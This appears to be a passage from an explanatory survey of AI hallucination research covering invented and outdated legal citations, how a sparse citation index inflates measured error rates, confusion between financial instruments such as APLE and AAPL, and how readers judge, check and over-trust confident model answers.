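Zhou and colleagues found that when an agent chose the right answer to a question with a fixed answer, its working still contained an error about the law 68% of the time on average. Errors about rank occurred alongside confusion between competing legal doctrines about seven times as often as expected by chance. The researchers suggest a common cause in how the agents link sources to doctrines, but a shared difficulty in the questions could produce the same pattern.

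### Real sections that don't fit the case

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured invented and mismatched citations on the same questions, which were drawn from Thai court decisions. The models had to give the verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. The main comparison tested 33 models on 500 cases. In one condition the models answered from memory, and in another they could search the law in force on the date of the decision.

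The researchers checked the citations against a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. They counted a citation as invented if the collection had no such law or the law had no such section. They left out citations they couldn't judge from the collection, including those to ministerial regulations.

The 33 models invented 19,815 citations when answering from memory, and most of these came from small models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section in 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one in 3,692. Most small models answered each question three times while the leading models answered once, which inflates the small models' share of the total but doesn't affect the percentages.

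About four in five of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist. The other 3,606 named a real law but gave a section it doesn't contain. The researchers matched law names approximately, so a badly garbled name for a real law would have counted as an invented law.

The leading models were much worse at citing the sections the court had relied on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model cites most of the court's sections and few others. The commercial models from large providers scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when answering from memory, even though several of them had invented almost nothing.

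The next table compares what the models invented from memory with their results when they could search. The last two columns average the matches over all questions.

| Model | Invented, from memory | Invented, with search | Cited sections that the court relied on | Court's sections that the model cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.0% | 39.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.03% | 0.0% | 54.9% | 85.7% |
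| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 35.5% | 57.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 25.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 23.9% | 18.8% |

With search, Nemotron 3 Nano almost stopped inventing sections, but it still found only about a quarter of the court's sections. Invention fell partly because the set-up had models copy a section's identifier from the retrieved text instead of recalling it from memory. Copying prevents a false number but doesn't help the model choose the right section.

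Claude Fable 5.1 cited more law than the court did, and much of the additional law may have been relevant, so the citations outside its 39.4% weren't necessarily mistakes. Across the models, some answers cited all of the court's sections and at least as many others. These answers scored above their model's average, and 78% of their extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's. Missing the court's sections is a clearer sign of a problem, and Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 33 models at avoiding this.

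Training on legal text didn't reliably prevent models from inventing citations. When a search tool was available, OpenThai 2.0 Legal never used it and invented 19.4% of its citations. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal used the tool and invented almost none, but from memory it invented 11.1%, slightly less than the 14.9% invented by the general model it came from.

### The cost of reading the wrong version

A model can cite the correct section of a law but apply the wrong version. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court considered whether a woman could inherit her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The law's list of eligible relatives did not include siblings, so the court ruled against her, but a later amendment added them. A model given the current text of the section answered that the sister could claim the money, but it agreed with the court when given the text from the time of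 the case.

Such changes are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited law that had since changed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court. Those records go back to 1935, but even among cases from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had relied on in each of 1,670 cases. In one run the models received the text in force on the date of the decision, and in another the text in force on 1 September 2026. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

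| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Points lost by reading the current text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment | 759 | 0.25 |
| Amendment that changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amendment that changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The 0.25 is an average over harmless and harmful amendments. One amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a section on dividing property after a divorce, and the outcome stayed the same. Another changed a cross-reference in the Bankruptcy Act from "the two preceding sections" to "Section 115". This small edit removed a protection for honest buyers in cases under section 114 and changed the answer to the question. Larger edits tended to cause larger losses, but edits that left the rule unchanged caused almost none, even when they were long.

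The 0.79-point loss from repealed law has a slightly different cause. The current text omits repealed sections, so the models were missing the relevant law rather than misled by what they read.

These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, and the wrong text seldom changed the verdict. When the models received the right version, the share of answers that agreed with the court rose from 57.6% to 59.2% for amended law and from 53.9% to 58.4% for repealed law. Most of the improvement was in the reasoning. But the best of the 13 models, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost more than the average: 0.45 points for amended law and 1.35 for repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues think that stronger models rely more on the text they receive. They didn't run this comparison on the leading commercial models, so it is uncertain whether the trend extends to them.

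Checking section numbers barely detects the problem. For amendments that changed the rule, reading the wrong version lowered the grade by 0.45 points but lowered the match with the court's citations by only 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The section number was usually right in both runs. The researchers also examined 53 sets of legal test questions from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded models on which version of the law they used.

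Limiting the search tool to law in force on the date of the decision recovered part of the loss. Compared with searching current law, the 13 models gained an average of 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The gain was limited because the dated search found only 48% of the court's sections and some models hardly searched.

### How the index changes the hallucination rate

Researchers who count invented provisions need a list of the real ones, and an incomplete list makes real provisions look invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the articles they cited appeared in an index of citations from Ukrainian court decisions.

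The first index, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records. Ten weeks later, a new version built from the same national register held 331 million. Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against both.

| Model | Citations missing from the sparse index | Citations missing from the dense index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
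| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

An earlier version of the paper presented the results from the sparse index as hallucination rates. The figures seemed believable, partly because they were close to those Magesh and colleagues had reported for commercial legal tools.

The sparse index mostly measured how often courts cite an article. Suppose an index keeps a random share *p* of all citation records, and courts have cited an article *k* times. The chance that the article appears in the index at least once is:

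1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.15%, roughly the share in the sparse index, an article with 1,000 citations has about a 78% chance of appearing. An article with 100 citations has about a 14% chance, even though it also exists. Ovcharov used this formula to predict the models' scores on the sparse index, with an average error of 1.8 percentage points. Real collections tend to gather whole courts or years at a time rather than sample at random, but the approximation worked well here.

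Ovcharov also checked 54 different citations from a separate legal chatbot that the sparse index had flagged. All 54 articles were real, according to a register of Ukrainian legislation. They included six consecutive articles on customs offences, cited in answer to a question on that subject. AI checkers of US case law had the same difficulty with decisions missing from their database.

The dense index flagged only four citations. Two were to invented articles numbered beyond the end of the code, such as Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at 193. The third was to a real article of the Labour Code that no court decision in the index had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, to Article 261 of the Labour Code. That code runs to Article 265, but the register had no text for 261 in any edition. Parliament may have repealed it, or the register may have been incomplete.

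The low rates on the dense index probably miss some fabricated citations. Ovcharov's program extracted only references to 16 codes and the constitution, so it would have missed a law with an invented name. In the Thai test, invented laws made up most of the fabricated citations. The dense index also contains some garbled entries, so a false reference is more likely to pass as real. Even so, the drop in the rate from about one in six to fewer than one in a hundred came entirely from changing the index, because the answers were identical.

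Too few citations were flagged with the dense index to show which of the four models was most reliable. On 100 questions, the difference between any two models could be due to chance. A larger set of questions might distinguish them, but only by how often they cite articles that don't exist.

A citation to the wrong rule would still pass a check against a complete index, as long as the rule exists. The founder's citation of 12 CFR 204 for a private offering would pass, as would Rule 10b-5 cited as the source of the defence for trading plans. Section 204.5 would pass whether the model described the emergency requirement of 2007 or the present rule on maintaining reserves. To catch these errors, someone has to find the text from the right agency and date and compare the claim with it. Ovcharov defines measures of whether courts cite an article in similar cases and whether it was in force at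 the relevant time, but has not yet calculated either.

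## Confusion between financial instruments

Apple Inc., the maker of the iPhone, trades on the Nasdaq exchange as AAPL. Apple Hospitality REIT, which owns hotels, trades on the New York Stock Exchange as APLE. If a client orders APLE and a language model reads it as AAPL, the client will receive Apple Inc. shares at their actual market price, and only the name on the receipt will look wrong.

### Why one company has many instruments

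A security is a tradable claim such as a share or a bond. "Financial instrument" is a broader term that also covers other tradable contracts. The issuer of a security is the legal entity that created it, which isn't always the company people have in mind. Toyota Motor Corporation issues Toyota's shares, for example, but a subsidiary called Toyota Motor Credit Corporation issues many of the group's US bonds. A listing is a security's admission to trading on a particular exchange.

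Companies often issue several classes of share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has Class A shares that carry one vote each and trade as GOOGL, and Class C shares that carry no vote and trade as GOOG. Their prices are usually close, so a quote for the wrong class looks plausible.

A depositary receipt is a certificate that trades in one country and represents shares in a company from another. Each of Alibaba's receipts in New York represents eight ordinary shares, which trade in Hong Kong. A model that confuses the two prices will be wrong by a factor of about eight, even after converting the currency.

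Bonds are even easier to mix up, because two bonds from one issuer may differ only in their maturity date or their coupon, the interest they pay each year. Apple has two bonds due in 2045, one with a coupon of 3.45% and the other with a coupon of 4.375%. The question "What does Apple's 2045 bond pay?" therefore has two correct answers, which differ by $9,250 a year on a holding of $1 million.

### Tickers, CUSIPs, ISINs and LEIs

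| Identifier | What it identifies | Length | Can it be reused? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticker | A security on a particular market | Usually 1 to 5 letters in the US | Yes |
| CUSIP | A security, mainly from the US or Canada | 9 characters | Not normally |
| ISIN | A security, worldwide | 12 characters | Not normally |
| LEI (Legal Entity Identifier) | A company or other legal entity | 20 characters | No |

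The first six characters of a CUSIP identify the issuer, the next two identify the security, and the last is a check digit. A US security's ISIN consists of "US", the CUSIP and a further check digit. The LEI follows the ISO 17442 standard, and its public register held more than 2.4 million entities in July 2023, according to *Transformer-based Entity Legal Form Classification* (Arimond, Molteni and colleagues, 2023).

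Each code leaves something out. Alphabet has only one LEI, so it can't distinguish GOOG shares from GOOGL shares. An ISIN can, but it doesn't specify the exchange. Apple's shares have the same ISIN in New York and in Frankfurt, where their ticker is APC.

Tickers are the least stable of the four. In 2021, META was the ticker of a fund that invested in virtual-reality companies. The fund gave it up in January 2022, and Facebook's parent company took it that June. A model's training text may therefore use META for two different securities, each correctly for its time. CUSIPs and ISINs avoid this problem, but a security's history is spread over two codes if it gets a new one after an event such as a reverse split, in which a company merges its shares into fewer, more valuable ones.

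### Near-identical names and codes

In *GenAI on Wall Street*, Shen (2025) uses the mix-up between APLE and AAPL as a hypothetical example of what could go wrong at an investment bank. In another of Shen's examples, the model gets the ticker right but treats an order for 234,000 Tesla shares as an order for $234,000 worth of shares. At Shen's assumed price of about $330 per share, the client would receive only about 709.

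*Extracting Structured Insights from Financial News* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a language model reads news articles and lists the companies mentioned, with their tickers. In one article about drug companies, the model gave Pfizer's ticker as PFI instead of PFE. PFI belonged to an Invesco fund that invests in financial companies.

The model may have invented the ticker PFI from the first three letters of "Pfizer" without ever confusing the company with that fund. Only 17,576 three-letter combinations exist, and exchanges have used many of them, so an invented ticker can easily match a real security. Counts of non-existent tickers will miss these guesses, as with guessed article numbers in a legal code. By contrast, a search of fund listings could have exposed the fund name that Claude invented for "PGGB".

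Most news about Alphabet applies equally to both of its traded share classes, GOOG and GOOGL, so the surrounding words rarely indicate which one a writer means. The difference matters when someone asks about voting rights or places an order.

People make the same kind of mistake. In early 2020, as the pandemic increased demand for video calls, investors rushed to buy shares in Zoom Video Communications, whose ticker is ZM. Some instead bought shares in Zoom Technologies, an unrelated company that had the more obvious ticker, ZOOM, and had published no financial information since 2015. They had apparently guessed the ticker from the company's name, as the model did with Pfizer. Zoom Technologies' share price multiplied, and the SEC suspended trading in its shares from 26 March to 8 April, partly because investors were confusing the two companies.

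### What a check digit catches

The last digit of an ISIN is a check digit, which lets a computer detect most typing errors. The calculation below gives the final 5 in Apple's ISIN, US0378331005.

1. Remove the final digit and replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. U becomes 30 and S becomes 28, which gives 3028037833100.
2. Starting with the last digit and moving left, double every second digit. The digits 0, 1, 3, 7, 0, 2 and 3 become 0, 2, 6, 14, 0, 4 and 6. Add the two digits of any result above 9, so 14 becomes 5. The total is 23.
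3. Add the digits that were skipped: 0 + 3 + 8 + 3 + 8 + 0 = 22. The overall total is 45.
4. The check digit is the number needed to reach the next multiple of ten. Here it is 50 − 45 = 5, which matches.

Only one of the ten possible final digits is valid for any given first eleven characters, so the check rejects about nine in ten random codes. It also catches every error in a single digit, because changing one digit always changes the last digit of the total.

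However, the check never catches a swap for another real security, because every real ISIN passes. Apple Hospitality's ISIN, US03784Y2000, is as valid as Apple's. The two codes also start similarly. CUSIP issuer numbers run roughly in alphabetical order, so companies with similar names often have similar codes.

Alphabet's ISINs are even more similar. GOOG's is US02079K1079 and GOOGL's is US02079K3059. They differ in two digits, but the changes cancel out in the checksum, so both codes end in 9. A model that confuses them gives a valid ISIN for the wrong share class.

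### Matching names and tickers from memory

In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) gave models stock symbols from US exchanges and asked for the company names. GPT-4 declined to answer 42.3% of the questions and got 90.4% of the rest right, so about 52% of all its responses were right and 5.5% were wrong. Llama 2 7B chat, a small open model, got only 16.5% right, but its score rose to 69.3% when it was given passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

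In one error, GPT-4 matched the ticker PERF to Perfumania Holdings, a perfume retailer that had left the stock exchange. Kang and Liu attribute the error to outdated knowledge. PERF has belonged to Perfect Corp., a beauty-software company, since 2022, so GPT-4 also named the wrong company.

Newer models do much better with large companies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FinAI Data Assistant*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the names of companies in the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500, two US stock indexes, and asked for their tickers. On the Nasdaq-100, GPT-4.1 missed one ticker and the other two models made no errors. Accuracy was also high on the S&P 500, though slightly lower for its latest members than for those already in the index before the models' training data ended.

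These are among the companies that people write about most, so the test provides little evidence about smaller ones such as Apple Hospitality. It also doesn't cover share classes. Both indexes include GOOG and GOOGL, so the name "Alphabet" alone has no single correct ticker.

Very short tickers are also ambiguous, at least for older models. *Generalized Stock Price Prediction for Multiple Stocks Combined with News Fusion* (2026) used tickers to help GPT-2 and Llama 2 pick out relevant news, but notes that "F" for Ford and "T" for AT&T have many other meanings and recommends using full company names instead.

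### Wrong period, wrong company, wrong version

No published work appears to measure how often current models confuse one financial instrument with another, but several tests from 2026 measure related errors.

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. In eight of their set-ups, agents could query a financial database. Of those agents' 4,000 answers, 524 were wrong, and the researchers attributed 501 of the errors to the agents.

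| Cause of the agents' errors | Errors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong period | 213 | 43% |
| Wrong measure, such as gross instead of net production | 83 | 17% |
| Wrong field, such as a quarterly value instead of a year-to-date one | 52 | 10% |
| Wrong sign | 35 | 7% |
| Poor search | 18 | 4% |
| Other | 100 | 20% |

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, made 46 errors, 29 of which concerned the time period. In a typical case, a company's financial year ended in March 2023. The agent queried the database for 2023, but the database labels financial years by the year they start, so it returned the wrong year's figure. Kim and Huang blame the tool's documentation, which didn't explain the labels. Many of these errors are therefore partly due to the database, and clearer documentation could prevent them.

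The list has no category for mistaking one company for another. One likely reason is that the questions clearly named the company. The test also couldn't detect confusion between share classes, because Alphabet's revenue is the same for GOOG and GOOGL.

Models confuse companies more often when a question involves more than one. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on company reports to the SEC, with 2,500 questions about single passages and 2,500 that compared companies. The models received the relevant passages. They misidentified a company 3,964 more times on the comparison questions than on the single-passage questions. With 42,500 answers to the comparison questions, that is about nine more errors per hundred answers if each answer counts at most once.

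In one example, a model comparing the finances of two companies, Cadiz and Houston, credited Cadiz with Houston's improved cash position, when Cadiz's had worsened. It also mixed figures from 2021 into an analysis of 2020. The confusion came from having passages about both companies in the same prompt, not from similar names.

GPT-5 with web search was the best model on the comparison questions, with 43.6% of its answers fully correct, against 82.7% for human experts. It did about equally well on questions about single passages, with 43.0% correct. But 28.6% of its comparison answers contained factual errors or contradictions, compared with 15.4% of its single-passage answers. Most of its other failures were incomplete answers, so comparing companies led GPT-5 to give more false answers and fewer incomplete ones.

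The same study had 2,500 questions that followed one company over several years. Errors about time were most common there, at 5.03%. In one case, a model gave the correct figures, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years.

A program can also use the wrong version of a record and still produce the expected answer. In *BuySideFlow*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agent set-ups 408 Chinese investment research tasks, many of which required using only what investors could have known on a past date. The agents, which used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got the expected result on 16.2% to 36.8% of the tasks, depending on the set-up.

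Experts then examined 900 of the runs. Of the 380 with accepted results, 193 broke a rule about dates or versions. In a task about companies listed on 31 October 2023, for example, one program selected companies listed today, which would leave out any that had since left the exchange. When the researchers altered the data to see whether such faults could affect the result, 113 of the 193 programs crashed or gave a different answer from the reference program. The study doesn't count wrong securities separately.

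Other work describes similar failures without measuring how common they are. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports answers that use a paragraph about the right company but the wrong period, and *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports answers that mix currencies or figures from different firms. To measure instrument confusion directly, researchers would need questions whose answers depend on the instrument, such as how many votes a share carries or what the coupon of a particular bond is.

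### Looking up facts by identifier

A system can reduce confusion by converting a name into a stable code once and using that code for every later step. In Kim and Huang's database, an agent looks up the company's internal identifier, finds the right financial measure, and then requests the value for a period. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of the questions correctly with the database and 70.8% with web search alone. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 90.8% with the database and 19.8% with web search alone, partly because its search tool returned only short extracts.

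Both researchers work for Daloopa, which owns the database they drew the questions from. This probably exaggerates the database's advantage over web search, but not the basic benefit of storing the figures under the right company.

An identifier also helps a system search documents. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested retrieval on 167,050 SEC filings from 10,511 companies. Ordinary vector search, which finds passages whose meaning resembles the question, succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts when the question named a company and the answer was in one document. This is understandable, because thousands of companies describe their risks and revenues in similar language. The paper recommends using a stable identifier to limit the search to the right company's filings first. The test used only 20 questions, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

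Database lookup fails if the model first matches a company's name to the wrong code. If a model changes APLE to AAPL, the database will return Apple Inc.'s ISIN, price and latest profits. These will be accurate and consistent with one another, which makes the error harder to notice than if the model had mixed facts about both companies.

Dolphin and colleagues therefore check each ticker the model produces. Their system looks up the ticker's official name and has the model check whether it matches the company in the article. If it doesn't, the system searches more than 42,000 pairs of names and tickers for the most similar name. The model then checks the new match, and the system drops the company if that fails too. In the example, "Pfizer" doesn't match the Invesco fund, so the system replaces PFI with PFE.

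The repair relies on similar spelling, so it can't link "Google" to "Alphabet". The researchers add such links by hand, and their example links Alphabet only to GOOG. The system also removes endings such as "Class A" before comparing names. This helps it find the company but discards the share class, which is acceptable for labelling news but not for placing orders.

In 90% of 5,530 articles, the system found at least all the tickers that the publishers had supplied. This figure measures how often it missed a company, not how often it gave a wrong ticker.

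*LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that stores the alternative names it has learned for each company and reuses them. This saves work and keeps the results consistent, but the system would presumably also reuse a name matched to the wrong company until someone corrected the match.

### Matching company records across borders

Language models can also help resolve confusion. Spain's central bank has to decide whether foreign companies named in banks' reports match official records, despite abbreviations, missing accents and old names. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025) tested several methods on records of Portuguese companies. Its percentages imply 63 scored cases, with 58 matches and five non-matches.

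| Method | Correct, out of 63 | Non-matches wrongly accepted, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 59 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity, a simple comparison of text | 59 | 1 |
| Accepting every record | 58 | 5 |

Qwen2.5 was the most accurate, at 95.24%, but a program that accepted everything would have scored 92.06%. The paper's abstract states that the language models had fewer false acceptances than traditional methods, but cosine similarity actually had the fewest. There were only five non-matches, so none of these differences is reliable.

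The central bank also rejects records for spelling mistakes. One training example labels "ENGENHARI DE SOFWARE LDA" as different from "ENGENHARIA DE SOFTWARE LDA", although both could well refer to the same company. A model that accepted such a record would break the bank's rule without confusing two companies. Qwen2.5 recognised 57 of the 58 true matches, which is some evidence that models can recognise a match despite variations in a name, but the study barely tests whether they can distinguish companies with similar names.

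## Why confident errors go unnoticed and which checks expose them

A model that misreads APLE, a hotel company's stock ticker, as AAPL will report Apple Inc.'s profits as fluently as it would have reported the hotel company's. It produces true and false sentences by the same process, predicting one token after another, so good grammar, precise detail and a confident tone are weak evidence that a sentence is true. Danny Oppenheimer, a professor of decision sciences, notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can reveal a speaker's doubt, and that AI offers fewer such cues.

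Post-training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning weakened GPT-4's calibration, and scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" favour confident answers. The effect varies, though. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites some studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better and others in which longer reasoning led to more hallucinations.

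### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to a number inside the model, to the words of its answer or to a judgement in the reader's mind.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | The probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer | 46% for "1931" |
| Stated confidence | What the answer says about its own reliability | "I am sure the lock opened in 1931" |
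| Inferred confidence | The reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right | 95% |

The two percentages come from an illustration in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Readers normally see only the words. Even the token probability differs from the probability that a statement is true, because a model can split it between several wordings of one answer, such as "1931" and "in 1931", and can give a common misconception a high probability.

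Good calibration would not be enough to identify the false statements. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and 60% of its answers are right. Yona and colleagues point out that this model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Separating right answers from wrong ones requires discrimination, which researchers usually measure with AUROC. In this setting, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

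*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that hallucination is one form of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. Better calibration would make a model's expressions of doubt more trustworthy on average. But someone looking for the one false sentence in a report needs discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence is lower for false sentences than for true ones.

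### How well readers judge answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination in models and people. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of their estimates with that of the model's own probabilities.

| Model | Type of question | Model's probabilities | Readers |
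| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities were useful for judging which answers to doubt, but readers received little of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The three models, all now old, were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had picked questthat covered a wide range of model confidence. Readers would probably overestimate the models less on easier questions.

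In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. Longer explanations raised it without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the model's answer and a statement of how sure it was.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own probability. Readers were noticeably better at judging these answers. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. When people overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

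### Who checks, and what makes them check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they check its output at least some of the time.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions each, along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did. The study detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers, but people who trusted chatbots less checked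 more.

Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict whether people reached the right answer. This is partly because the researchers chose questions with confusing search results and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer, which a hasty search could seem to confirm. Consulting another AI tool did predict accuracy across all the questions, but when the chatbot was wrong, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases, even though it gave the same facts.

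Few people follow a chatbot's links to its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Click and hover rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot, though these rates are rough because the sample was so small.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School secretly programmed a chatbot to give some people wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes three experiments in which more than 1,300 people tried to solve puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment,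 those who opened the chat followed its advice more than 90% of the time when it was correct and about 80% of the time when it was incorrect. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

Bad advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise say "I don't know." In a study by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, the share who said this fell from 44% to 3% when they had AI advice, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The advice was presumably wrong most of the time, so these figures show how people treat bad advice rather than the usual effect of a chatbot.

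Paying people for accuracy barely helped in that study. In Shaw and Nave's work, payment combined with immediate feedback on each answer made people far more likely to override wrong advice. Feedback may matter more than payment, but people seldom get it in ordinary use. For example, a lawyer may not learn that a precedent is false until the other side replies.

Displaying a model's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four. Without an uncertainty display, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Highlighting uncertain words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. When each step of the reasoning had a score, people opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%.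 None of the displays improved accuracy.

This result may differ from the finding that "I am not sure" helps readers because the two studies used different signals. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's probabilities, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The step-by-step display used scores that the model gave itself when asked, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. People who see a detailed score may also feel that the answer has already been checked.

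Source passages appear to help people check AI output more than explanations do. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. They judged the data about as well with the relevant passages as with the full text. AI-written explanations saved time but made people less likely to notice errors.

People's working habits also affect whether they notice errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and logged how people used them. The study had 77 participants, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Those who relied too heavily on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and started without reading the task properly.

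### A spot check of twenty references

Suppose a report has 20 references, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the report has about a 33% chance of containing at least one false reference.

If exactly one of 20 references is false, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the reader will find five sound references and may trust the other 15 more than before. To have a 90% chance of finding the false one, the reader would have to check 18.

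The reader usually doesn't know whether any reference is false. If a report has 20 references, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, there is a 33% chance that at least one is false. If the reader checks five and finds no errors, the chance that at least one of the remaining 15 is false is 26%. Rare errors also discourage checking, because at this rate a reader would have to look up 50 references on average to find a false one.

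Someone who can't check everything should start with the references the conclusion depends on. They also need to read the relevant passage in each one, because looking up a title won't reveal a misused source.

### Comparing repeated answers

Automatic checks can examine every sentence, and some need no outside source. The best known is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024 in the study that used the sotorasib example. It works in three steps:

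1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" go together.
3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group, and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*.

If ten answers about Marta Oldenkamp's lock give 1934 five times, 1931 three times and 1929 twice, the entropy is about 1.03, using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. A high value is a sign that the model is guessing. Yona and colleagues report that the method's AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in the 2024 study.

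Semantic entropy fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven sets of questions with four models, usually with ten answers to each question. On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, all the answers fell into a single group in 39% of the cases where the model was wrong, which made semantic entropy zero. On a set of financial texts with similar fictional names and nearby figures, this happened in 99% of such cases. With GPT-5.4, the method's AUROC on the financial texts was 0.492, no better than chance.

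Part of that failure may come from how the answers were grouped rather than from the model repeating itself exactly. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose texts scored above a similarity threshold, so two summaries that differ in one figure could land in the same group. A related score that uses the degree of similarity, without forming groups, reached 0.750 on the same GPT-5.4 answers but only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini, so it is not a dependable remedy.

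Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that semantic entropy misses when it groups answers by meaning. In one example, the model got a date right except for the year, writing 2021 instead of 2022. The example came from a set of finance and law questions on which a score based on token probabilities reached 0.721 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.507 for semantic entropy. But some errors pass both tests. Among wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group, 21% to 56%, depending on the question set, had less token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

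A classifier that combined both signals was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. It needs examples of right and wrong answers from the field where it will be used, and the researchers did not test whether it works in other fields.

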